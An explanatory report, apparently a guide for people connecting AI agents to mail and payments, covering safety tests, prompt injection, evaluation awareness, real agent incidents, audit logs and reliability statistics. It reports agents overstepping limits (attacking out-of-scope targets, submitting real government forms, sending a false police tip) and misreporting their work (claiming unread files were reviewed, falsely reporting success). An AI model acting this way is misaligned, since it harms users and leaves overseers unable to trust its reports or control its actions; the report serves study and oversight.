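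Clear written limits appear to help, though they are not a guarantee. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled the internet out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). A user who connects a mailbox could reasonably add a sentence such as "never send anything to a new address", even if it seems obvious.

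### Agents that keep working

Most tests end after one task, but a personal agent may work for months and carry notes from one job to the next. For the launch of dots, OpenAI added tests of this situation. In one, something changed partway through the task, such as the user withdrawing a permission. Dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 with an explicit change of permission. In the other four, it was somewhat unclear what the dot was allowed to do.

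Another test gave a dot a first task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one. What the dot was allowed to do often changed without notice, so it had to infer the current limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. OpenAI found no severe violations. Moderate ones, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks or editing a shared document, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five intervening tasks and 19.7% of runs with ten.

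Two data points are too few to assume that the rate keeps doubling. But twelve tasks is a quiet day for an always-on agent, so its real workload goes well beyond the longest run in the test. Taken with the 17 explicit cases and UK AISI's result, the finding suggests that these agents follow stated limits better than limits they have to infer. It is therefore probably worth restating the rules when a job changes.

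### Prompt injection

Testers measure resistance to prompt injection by planting attacks in what an agent reads and counting how often the agent carries on with the user's request. One of OpenAI's older tests, on connected apps, used a fixed set of known attacks. GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of them and GPT-5.5 resisted practically all. OpenAI then retired the test because it was no longer difficult for recent models.

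Its replacement uses GPT-Red, a model that generates new attacks. Resistance to hidden instructions on this test rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, OpenAI reported. The remaining 0.21% looks negligible, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is:

1 − 0.9979^100 ≈ 0.19, or 19%

At the earlier rate of 96.23%, the same calculation gives 98%. This shows that a user's risk depends on how many attacks the agent encounters as well as on its score for a single attempt. Neither figure predicts the risk for an ordinary mailbox, because most people's email contains few attacks aimed at agents and attempts are not independent in practice. An attacker who sends the same email 100 times may fail every time, while one who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula implies.

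Another reason for caution about the 99.79% is that OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's attacks in training, so Astra had been trained against the same kind of attacker that later tested it. The security company Gray Swan supplied an outside check with 1,810 attacks from its own collection, designed to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise systems or move money without permission. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

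If the attempts were independent and all scenarios equally difficult, 8.5% over 15 attempts would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt, nearly three times the failure rate on OpenAI's own test. The attacks differ, so the two figures need not agree. In July, Sol had a perfect score after rounding on the test of connected apps and 0.91 on a similar test of search and other tools, yet the Gray Swan attacks were expected to succeed at least once in more than a quarter of scenarios. A resistance score depends as much on the strength of the attacks as on the agent, and a perfect score usually means that the testers need harder attacks.

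Instructions can also come from other agents. OpenAI gave its models a browsing task and access to a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol posted or replied in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol, released later in September, followed them in 11% of the runs in which it found the board, so a buyer cannot assume that all models in a newer family are equally resistant.

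The tests of dots were closer to home use. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks meant to make it reveal private information, forward mail or divert a payment. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In a second test, the attacking model repeatedly revised a single email in response to the dot's behaviour, and it failed in all 2,638 valid attempts. These are the most encouraging results in the card for someone thinking of connecting a mailbox. However, the emails within a run all went to the same dot and came from the same attacking model, so the 16,600 attacks are much weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated attacks would be.

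Human testers had more success. They posed as colleagues, shopping sites and other automated agents, and their early attempts revealed weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for approval. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy and found that this fixed those problems in the scenarios it retested. It launched dots while still working on other known vulnerabilities. It reasoned that the remaining attacks usually needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques, and were often hard to reproduce. That decision is defensible for an average customer, but less reassuring for someone who has told a dot never to ask permission or whom a skilled attacker has a particular reason to target.

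### Evaluation awareness

To trust any of these results, we have to assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would in a real account. But a model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. It may then behave better because it expects a grade, or worse because it concludes that nothing in the simulation matters. Researchers usually look for signs of this awareness in the reasoning the model writes before it acts.

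OpenAI found such signs in 9.6% of Astra's replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% of Sol's and 0.76% of the original work. When it excluded every task in which either model showed them, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This supports the claim that Astra really does behave better than Sol. But the exclusion removes only tasks in which a model wrote down its suspicion, and OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

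Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found far more awareness of being tested in its own scenarios. The possibility of a test came up in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In one scenario, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra in either direction, because there was so much awareness and so little time for testing.

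Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had faced the same problem a year earlier. It ran tests that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone, but left the full results out of the model's system card, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted. The model had shown many clear signs of recognising the scenarios, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in a real situation.

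A model's claim that it is in a test can also be mistaken or insincere. During a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers download most Python software. According to Anthropic, the model repeatedly wrote that it thought it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic edited the record of the incident to make the real setting more obvious and ran the model again, the model still took offensive actions. So a model's belief that the setting is artificial is not enough reason to dismiss bad behaviour in a test.

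On September 9, six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a caveat that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Two results in the same card show why. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. But in UK AISI's hacking challenges, which also tempted the model to go beyond its assigned target, Astra did so in 12% of the runs with less explicit instructions. UK AISI cautions that Astra often considered whether the setting was simulated, and that it does not yet know how much this affected the result. Even so, the first test alone would have given too good an impression of Astra.

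### A halted release and some unexpected forms

Imperfect tests are still valuable if a bad result has consequences. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for falling slightly short of its standard on scope, despite having a strong commercial reason to release it. That decision is better evidence of serious testing than a high score would be. But customers learn little from "slightly short" unless they know the standard. The standard presumably allows some failures, since OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month with 34 serious flags in its simulation.

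Tests can also fail when evaluators check the wrong place. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on outside websites, including US federal, state and local government sites. Many of these incidents happened during Anthropic's own evaluations. The State Department separately confirmed that an Anthropic model submitted 19 visa applications in August 2025 and another in May 2026, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). The department did not process any of them.

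Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes three cases with different causes:

- An unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead.
- Testers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final step of a form. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.
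- Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached one about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It sent the police a tip claiming to remember someone "matching the description", although the page described no suspect.

The first was a workaround, the second was a misreading of a web page, and the third involved a gap in the rules. In the third case, Haiku's instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information, but not from submitting forms. A spam filter caught the tip before any detective saw it. Anthropic said Haiku seemed to be producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

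Anthropic had considered Haiku 4.5's blackmail and murder tests too unreliable to report in full. The model's failures here were much more ordinary and closer to what a personal agent might do with a tax return or an insurance claim. A technical block on submitting anything to a live site would have stopped all three failures, whereas a list of forbidden steps would have to anticipate each cause separately.

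Anthropic cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It is also correcting training exercises that had rewarded models for working around restrictions on their tools. New software to detect and block such behaviour stopped every reported case when Anthropic tested it, but that is to be expected of a tool built in response to known cases. Anthropic said that training models to behave well may not be enough without restricted access and continuous monitoring.

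### Who runs the tests and publishes the results

Nearly all the scores in this section come from developers testing their own products. Outside testers contributed some of the most informative results, but they worked on terms the developer largely controlled. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of them. Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it used the older GPT-5.5 to compare evaluation awareness. OpenAI published the findings of Apollo, UK AISI and Gray Swan in its own system card. To its credit, it included UK AISI's results, which are among the least flattering in the document.

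Outsiders depend on developers even more for news of failures. After Anthropic first disclosed security incidents in July, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not fully answered basic questions, including which models and periods its review of 141,006 test runs covered and whether the three incidents it had found were the only ones. Anthropic later found others. A review of 481 million transcripts identified four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic then extended its search to tests in which it had deliberately allowed internet access, and found the submitted forms.

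Reporting can also be slow. Haiku sent its false tip on July 18, Anthropic found it on September 28, and the Philadelphia police heard about it on October 7. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reported that the police called the delay "unacceptable". The first visa applications had gone unreported for more than a year. On the day of Anthropic's disclosure, the US government announced that AI companies must notify affected parties of such incidents, but PJ Media noted that it specified no penalty for companies that don't.

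Independent researchers can sometimes detect failures without a developer's help. The research lab Transluce recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents probably linked to OpenAI, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. Such detection works only when an agent leaves traces in public, so nobody outside the company would notice an agent that misfiled a customer's email.

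The number of failures a developer has disclosed is a poor measure of how safe its products are. Anthropic's count rose each time the company searched more widely, and a developer that reports no incidents may not have searched at all. Someone choosing an agent would learn more by asking how many runs the developer examined, what it looked for, and whether anyone outside the company could check.

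## Can an audit log show what the agent actually did?

Anthropic found the forms its models had submitted by searching transcripts of their work. A user who connects a mailbox to an agent also needs to check what it did, though on a smaller scale, and the easiest way is to ask the agent. Matt Fredrikson, founder of the AI security company Gray Swan, told CBS News that consumers can ask for a plain-language summary of how an agent completed its tasks. But that summary comes from the same model whose work the user is trying to check.

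In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers were invited to spend two weeks trying to break several agents that had real email accounts. One researcher told an agent called Ash a made-up password, asked it to keep the secret, and later pressed it to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. With the researcher's approval, it reset its own mail software, which cut off its access to the account, and claimed that the secret was gone. Its owner then checked the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there. The next day, the owner asked Ash for a summary of the previous day to post online, and Ash wrote that "nuclear options work".

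Fredrikson does not rely on summaries alone. He also monitors his own agents with tools that his company builds, which most consumers don't have.

### Three records of one action

An audit log records each action, its time, its authority and its result so that someone can check them later. The harness can write the log as it passes tool calls to outside services, so the log is separate from the agent's own description of what it did, which is text the model generates. The email provider or bank keeps a third record of what reached its systems.

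The agent Ash said that the secret no longer existed. The provider's mailbox still contained the message, which was enough to show that the claim was false. Finding out why it was false would have required a harness log, which would have shown that Ash ran a command that reset the local mail software.

*Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, describes an employee whose Muse ended a chat about fishing weather by telling him his balances at Capital One and Charles Schwab. He had never shared a bank account with it and feared that he was seeing someone else's. Meta said that many such messages were hallucinations, meaning the model had made up the details. A leak and a hallucination could produce the same message, but a log of everything that entered the model's context would distinguish them, because a leaked balance would appear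 in it.

Provider records have gaps too. They show that an email went out, but not what the user asked for. When an agent works through a browser where the user is signed in, the provider may be unable to tell the agent's actions from the user's.

### How often agents misstate their work

The most direct measurement comes from Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked coding agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a billing service, and to report how they had done so. All the files fitted within each model's context. A program then checked which files the agent had opened, and counted a file as read if the model had received at least one line unique to it.

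Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A second model compared the agents' reports from these incomplete runs with the program's measurements and classified 80.4% of them as misleading. In some, the agents falsely claimed a full review, and in others they didn't mention the unread files.

| Model | Runs with a file unread | Of those, falsely claimed a full review | Of those, did not mention the gap |
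|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 57.6% | 37.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 9.8% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55.0% | 30.0% |
| All twelve models | 67.9% | 52.8% | 27.5% |

Grok rarely made a false claim outright, but about two-thirds of its incomplete reviews gave no hint that anything was missing. Gemini's figures cover only two of the five tasks because it refused the others. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

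In this study, 366 runs were complete and 622 were incomplete with a misleading report. Users see only the report. If they assumed the review was complete whenever the report admitted no gap, they would have been right at most 37% of the time (366 of 988 runs).

File reviews are long and tedious, so this figure probably overstates the problem for a task like sending one invoice. It is more relevant to requests like "go through all my mail from the landlord". In a small example from *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked an agent to list every email from the past 12 hours, and it returned six. When he asked it to check again, it returned 18.

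*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests agents on tasks closer to everyday use in AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps whose databases show what an agent really changed. When agents designed to signal that they had finished failed a task, they falsely claimed success 75.8% of the time. At that rate, an agent that fails one task in ten would falsely report success on roughly 8% of all tasks. False success was more common on easier tasks, because agents claimed to have finished after very little exploration. Users may also be least likely to check these tasks.

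Newer models may be improving. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI tested many categories at once without correcting for differences that arise by chance. But while working on a research draft at OpenAI, Sol still wrote that an equation had been "computed and verified" despite having information to the contrary. When challenged, it found that the program had inserted the expected answer.

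Many false reports are mostly true, which makes them harder to notice. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 69.3% of the false claims in its sample as overstatements of success. One agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done". The person who had requested the changes never received them. A personal agent could similarly write a good reply, leave it in the drafts folder and report that it was sent.

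An agent's report of what it did is therefore best treated as a lead to check. It can point the user to the right email or payment, and an admission of failure is worth acting on at once because it takes little effort to check. A claim of success needs support from another record when the result matters.

### What a log entry should contain

The table shows an invented entry for the invoice in the first section. The harness writes it when the email goes out.

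| Field | Invented entry | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 1042; 9 November 2026, 10:02:14 | the order of events |
| User's request | "Bill the magazine for my March article" | whether the action served the request |
| Authority | token for sending mail; user approved this recipient and attachment at 10:02:11 | whether the agent had permission |
| Data read | the editor's letter of commission, message 88317 | where the fee and address came from |
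| Tool call | send email to the editor's address with invoice-031.pdf attached | what the agent tried to do |
| Result | provider accepted the message at 10:02:15 and returned its own message number | whether it worked, and which provider record to compare |
| Version | the exact model, harness and tool definitions in use | whether other errors have the same source |

Logs often lack some of these details. Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a draft internet standard for agent authorisation lists seven minimum fields for an audit record but does not require details such as the recipient. A log that met this minimum could show that the agent sent an email, but not that it went to the wrong Sam.

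The authority field needs particular care. In a hypothetical teaching example from Zhao and colleagues, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. Its agent emails a document to a press address and logs a confirmation from the chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and document. The confirmation shows that someone clicked a button, or at least that the agent recorded a click, but not what the person agreed to. An approval is much better evidence if a system outside the agent's control issues it before the email is sent and ties it to a particular recipient and attachment.

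A claim about every email is easier to refute than to support. In the same example, one authenticated email without approval would refute the firm's claim, provided the server's log is complete. To support the claim, an auditor has to match every external email to an approval, and losing a single hour of records can leave the claim unresolved.

If a log records what the agent read, users can check it for answers they would otherwise have to investigate. Another Meta employee was alarmed when Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app she had not connected to Muse. A colleague discovered that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. A log entry listing "phone notification" as the source would have explained the reminder immediately.

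Developers can also log the model's written reasoning, which consumers seldom see in full. In OpenAI's tests, automated monitors detected misbehaviour substantially better when they had access to this reasoning than when they had only the actions and final messages. The reasoning alone was not enough, because in some tests with broken tools, Sol's reasoning included a plan to disclose the failure, but its final message presented unverified work as complete.

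### How a hash chain reveals changes

A log is weak evidence if someone can quietly edit it afterwards. Engineers guard against this with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of text. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, links its entries with a standard hash function called SHA-256:

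hash of entry n = SHA-256(hash of entry n − 1, n, contents of entry n)

Suppose a log has three entries.

1. Entry 1 records a mailbox search. The program calculates its hash, A, from a fixed starting value and the entry's contents.
2. Entry 2 records the sent invoice. The program stores A in it and calculates a new hash, B, from A and the contents.
3. Entry 3 records a calendar change. The program stores B in it and calculates C.
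4. Someone later alters the recipient in entry 2. A checker recalculates the hash of entry 2 and gets a result other than B, so the chain is broken.
5. To hide the change, the forger has to replace B with the new hash, which alters entry 3, and then recalculate every later hash as well.

Anyone with full control of the log can carry out step 5 and produce a consistent chain. Deleting the most recent entries also leaves a shorter but valid chain. The remedy is to give the latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals. A forger who rewrites the log cannot change the outside party's copy, so the two will no longer match.

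Linked hashes are older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces them to the cryptographers Haber and Stornetta, who used them to prove when a document existed. A related method protects the public logs of certificates that browsers use to identify websites.

The outside copy matters most when the company itself is under suspicion. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a log an operator keeps in its own systems can provide evidence of tampering, but readers still have to trust the operator. A user in a dispute with an agent's maker would have good reason to want a hash that the maker could not replace.

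### Missing entries and false ones

A hash chain can reveal later changes to a log's entries, but it can't show whether an entry was true when the harness wrote it or whether any actions are missing. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another design for tamper-evident logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

Finding missing entries requires a record that the agent does not write. If the harness log lists 198 sent emails for a month and the provider's delivery record lists 200, the two extra messages may be the user's own, or the agent may have sent them by a route that the harness did not monitor. The checker could tell which if the mail system recorded the program that sent each message, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. The checker also has to look for emails that appear only in the harness log, because these may have failed to send or may never have existed. It should match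 messages one by one rather than compare totals, since one missing entry and one false entry would leave the totals equal.

The Sent folder is a convenient substitute for a delivery record, but only if the agent cannot delete from it. Using a token without delete permission therefore makes the folder more reliable evidence and also limits the damage the agent can do. Bank statements are harder for an agent to alter, and also matter when a customer disputes a payment.

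The agent must not be able to write to its own log. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agents kept daily logs that were supposed to allow only additions, yet they could modify any file in their workspace, including those logs. Such an agent could delete the record of a mistake while cleaning up its files. An attacker who can use prompt injection to make an agent forward a document can also tell it to delete the log entry. In a safer design, the harness or a separate server writes each entry as the tool call passes through, and the agent has no tool or credential that gives it access to the stored log. *aiAuthZ* keeps the log on a different machine from the agent.

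Even this arrangement captures only the actions that pass through the recorder. An agent that can run arbitrary commands on its computer may be able to contact a website directly. Blocking every other route to the internet makes the log more complete, and comparing the log with outside records tests whether the block works.

### The privacy cost

A log detailed enough to settle disputes can become a second copy of the user's private data. If it stores the full text of everything the agent read, someone who steals it gets much of what they would find in the user's mailbox, and possibly medical letters and bank details from other accounts. It also holds messages from people who never agreed to use an agent.

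One compromise is to store references and hashes instead of full texts. If the log holds only the hash of an invoice, a reader who later obtains the invoice can confirm that it is the one the agent sent. But a plain hash does not hide short or predictable information. Someone who knows that an entry contains a four-digit code can hash all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches.

Encryption offers more protection. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of entries by default and lets the owner disclose individual events, so a user could show a bank one payment without revealing a month of email. *aiAuthZ* also erases the encrypted contents after a set period. Its chain covers hashes of the contents, so the remaining log still passes verification. A reader can then prove that the agent sent a message at a certain time, but can no longer read the message in the log. Users therefore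 have to choose how long to keep the contents based on how long they might need the evidence, which is much longer for a tax payment than for a restaurant booking.

### Reading enough of the log in time

An always-on agent may produce thousands of entries a week, far more than most people will read. A random sample gives a known chance of finding a problem. If a share v of the entries contain violations, the chance of seeing at least one in n randomly chosen entries is:

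1 − (1 − v)^n

If 1% of entries are violations, a random sample of 300 has a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% are violations, the reader needs to sample about 3,000 entries for the same chance. Inferring the true error rate from a sample with no violations is a separate problem, and the answer depends on the length of the record.

The sample has to be random, because the latest 300 entries may all come from a quiet week. The formula also assumes that the reader recognises every violation. If the reader overlooks half, the chance of noticing at least one in 300 entries falls from 95% to 78%. That is a realistic assumption for a tired reader, because a violation such as an email to the wrong Sam looks ordinary. It makes more sense to check every payment, deletion and message to a new address, and to sample the rest.

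Software can read every entry, but it makes its own mistakes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports that language models used as judges took an agent's confident wording as evidence of success, and in AppWorld also gave credit for longer and more complex sequences of actions. Simple statistical classifiers ran 3,300 times faster than calls to a judge model, which makes it practical to scan every entry for suspicious reports. For emails and payments, a program can often avoid these mistakes by comparing the log with the provider's record.

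How soon someone checks an audit log matters as much as its accuracy, because even a perfect record can't prevent harm while it goes unread. Khaleej Times' *Google's Gemini AI carried out cyberattacks, guessed passwords* (2026) reports that Gemini broke into three organisations' systems by guessing login details during an evaluation in May 2026, and that Google discovered this only in July. Anthropic took ten weeks to find the false tip that its model had sent to the Philadelphia police.

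In the expected-loss formula, reading a log after the fact can increase only u, the share of harm that someone undoes. With the invented figures from the first section, an agent that sends 200 emails a month has an expected monthly loss of $6 when u is 0.5. If prompt reading raises u to 0.8, the loss falls to $2.40. If nobody reads the log until it is too late to correct anything, u is zero and the loss rises to $12. An immediate alert about a payment to a new recipient may therefore be worth more than a complete report at the end of the month.

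## How long a record of good behaviour is enough?

After a few weeks of finding nothing wrong in the log, most users will want to check less and delegate more. A clean record justifies some extra confidence, but working out how much takes care. The observed error rate is zero, and the usual formula for a margin of error also gives zero, which would imply that the agent never makes mistakes. Winkler, Smith and Fryback note in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the standard formula breaks down in this situation. It is better to ask how high the true error rate could be before such a clean record became surprising.

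### The rule of three

Suppose an agent gets each action wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of getting n actions right in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients, as a reminder that an operation with no reported complications may still be risky.

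| Clean actions in a row | Upper bound on error rate | Time needed at 20 emails a day | Time needed at four payments a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 50 days | 21 years |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 500 days | 208 years |

An agent that sends 20 emails a day sends 1,000 in 50 days. If all of them were correct, its error rate is probably below 0.3%, though at that rate it would still send almost two wrong emails a month. Payments accumulate much more slowly. At four a month, five years without an error is only 240 correct payments, which means the error rate is probably below 1.25%, or one wrong payment every 20 months. An agent with that error rate would make three wrong payments in five years on average, but it would have about a one-in-20 chance of making none.

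The bound is deliberately pessimistic, and the true error rate may be far lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such bounds. Adding up losses calculated from separate bounds for emails, payments and calendar changes will therefore give a total that is too high. The expected-loss formula needs a best estimate of the error rate, and a clean record can supply one only with an assumption about what the rate was likely to be before the record was seen.

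### One error, and a stated prior

A single error raises the bound without making the record worthless. The calculation now has to include the chance of exactly one error as well as the chance of none:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

After one error in n actions, the upper bound on the error rate is about 4.7/n. One wrong email in 1,000 raises the bound from 0.3% to 0.47%, and the agent must send about 580 more emails without an error, a month's work, to bring it back to 0.3%. One wrong payment in 240 raises the bound from 1.25% to about 2%, and it takes almost three years of correct payments to bring it back down.

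A Bayesian starts with a stated belief about the error rate, called a prior, and updates it as evidence arrives. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe the prior with two numbers, a and b. Their formula is for hours of operation, but it works almost as well for a count of actions. The prior then has roughly the weight of a errors in b earlier actions. After x errors in n real actions:

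expected error rate = (a + x) / (b + n)

The prior expectations of the two users below are invented for illustration. The first user has tried similar products and expects about one error in 100 actions. The second has read the vendor's advertising and expects one in 10,000.

| Prior | Expected rate at the start | After 1,000 clean emails | After 1,000 emails with one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 100 | 1% | 0.09% | 0.18% |
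| a = 1, b = 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.009% | 0.018% |

The first user learned a lot from the record, but the second learned almost nothing and is very confident mainly because of the advertising, as before. Strong prior beliefs are legitimate, but Littlewood and Strigini insist that such beliefs need a scientific foundation.

For an observer with no relevant knowledge, they suggest a prior equivalent to a = 1 and b = 0. The best estimate of the error rate after n clean actions is then 1/n, a third of the rule-of-three bound. The chance of completing another t actions without an error is n/(n + t), so an agent with 1,000 clean emails has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000. Other ways of representing ignorance are more generous, and a = 0.5, for example, raises that chance to 71%. But under any reasonable prior, five clean years of payments are not evidence that the agent will make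 no mistakes for fifty.

### Proving that software almost never fails

Aviation engineers faced this problem before AI agents existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A computer that just meets this standard would fail about once every ten billion hours, so a test of a single copy would take, on average, more than a million years to produce a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take about 114 years.

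*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers have about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To demonstrate with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, which a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover in about 12.5 years. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show an acceptable rate.

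Agents, too, can have both common, minor failures and rare, severe ones, but most of their users don't need one-in-a-billion reliability. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can measure low and moderate reliability. One wrong email in 1,000 is an ordinary target, and supporting it takes 3,000 emails without an error. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, also reject the common belief that their earlier paper set a fixed numerical limit. The reliability a company can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing the company can do.

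Butler and Finelli also found an exception that suits agents well. If a system acts rarely but each test is quick, engineers can test it far faster than it will run in practice. A system with one input a day, tested at ten inputs a second, would need only 1.3 years to reach their one-in-a-billion standard. An agent that pays four bills a month also acts rarely, so a developer could simulate a lifetime of its payments in days. However, Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that once simulation is easy, the main doubt is whether the test setup and its checker are trustworthy. The incorrect answer keys in τ-bench are an example of this problem.

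Butler and Finelli's contemporaries also hoped to reach very high reliability by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote. If two versions each failed once in 1,000 runs, and their failures were independent, they would fail together only once in a million runs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Pan and colleagues report that agents built on the same model also tend to fail together. So if an agent makes an error in 1% of its emails, and a second model checking them misses 1% of errors in general, the user can't assume that only one email in 10,000 will go wrong, because the first model's errors may be the hardest for the second to detect.

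Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes nothing is known about a car except its mileage. In a message to an engineering mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without many precautions, which justify some confidence before it drives a mile. An agent with a narrow token and good test results similarly deserves a better starting estimate than an unknown program. But Strigini adds that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on this prior confidence. He is sceptical of that confidence too, and in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025) he describes expensive analyses that claim accidents are extremely improbable as "so often wrong".

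### How a good record loses its value

All these formulas assume that the next action resembles the earlier ones. This assumption is much safer for aircraft software than for a personal agent, whose vendor may replace the model without the user noticing. Pan and colleagues treat evidence about reliability as expired once the agent's model, tools or data change. An update usually improves an agent overall, but it can make a particular behaviour worse, as when GPT-5.6 Sol scored below its predecessor at leaving users' changes alone. Even a repair may introduce a fault worse than the one it was meant to fix.

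Discarding the whole record after every update would be too strict, since successive models often have similar strengths. A user might decide that 1,000 emails sent by the old model count as 200 sent by the new one, which would raise the bound from 0.3% to 1.5%. The size of this discount is a judgement, and a run of harmless updates is only modest evidence that the next will be harmless. Littlewood and Strigini show that if we start from ignorance about a method and it succeeds in all n of its uses, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For an agent that has had four updates without trouble, this gives a 5/6 chance, or 83%, that the fifth will also go well.

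The tasks can also change. People tend to delegate harder work as they come to rely on an agent, so its record mostly covers easier jobs than the next one. If 900 of an agent's 1,000 clean emails were routine acknowledgements, its record for everything else is only 100 emails, which gives a bound of 3%. Repeated tasks also provide less evidence than the same number of varied ones, because an agent that handles one acknowledgement correctly will probably handle the next 50 correctly for the same reason. Pan and colleagues warn that failures of AI systems in real use often come in clusters, which a formula that assumes independent errors doesn't account for.

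A record is also only as clean as the checking behind it. If the user would notice a fraction d of errors, the bound becomes:

p ≈ 3 / (d × n)

For 1,000 apparently clean emails, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.6% if the user would notice half of all errors and 1.5% if they would notice a fifth. Someone who never compares the agent's reports with the log or the Sent folder would notice almost no errors, so they can conclude almost nothing from a clean record.

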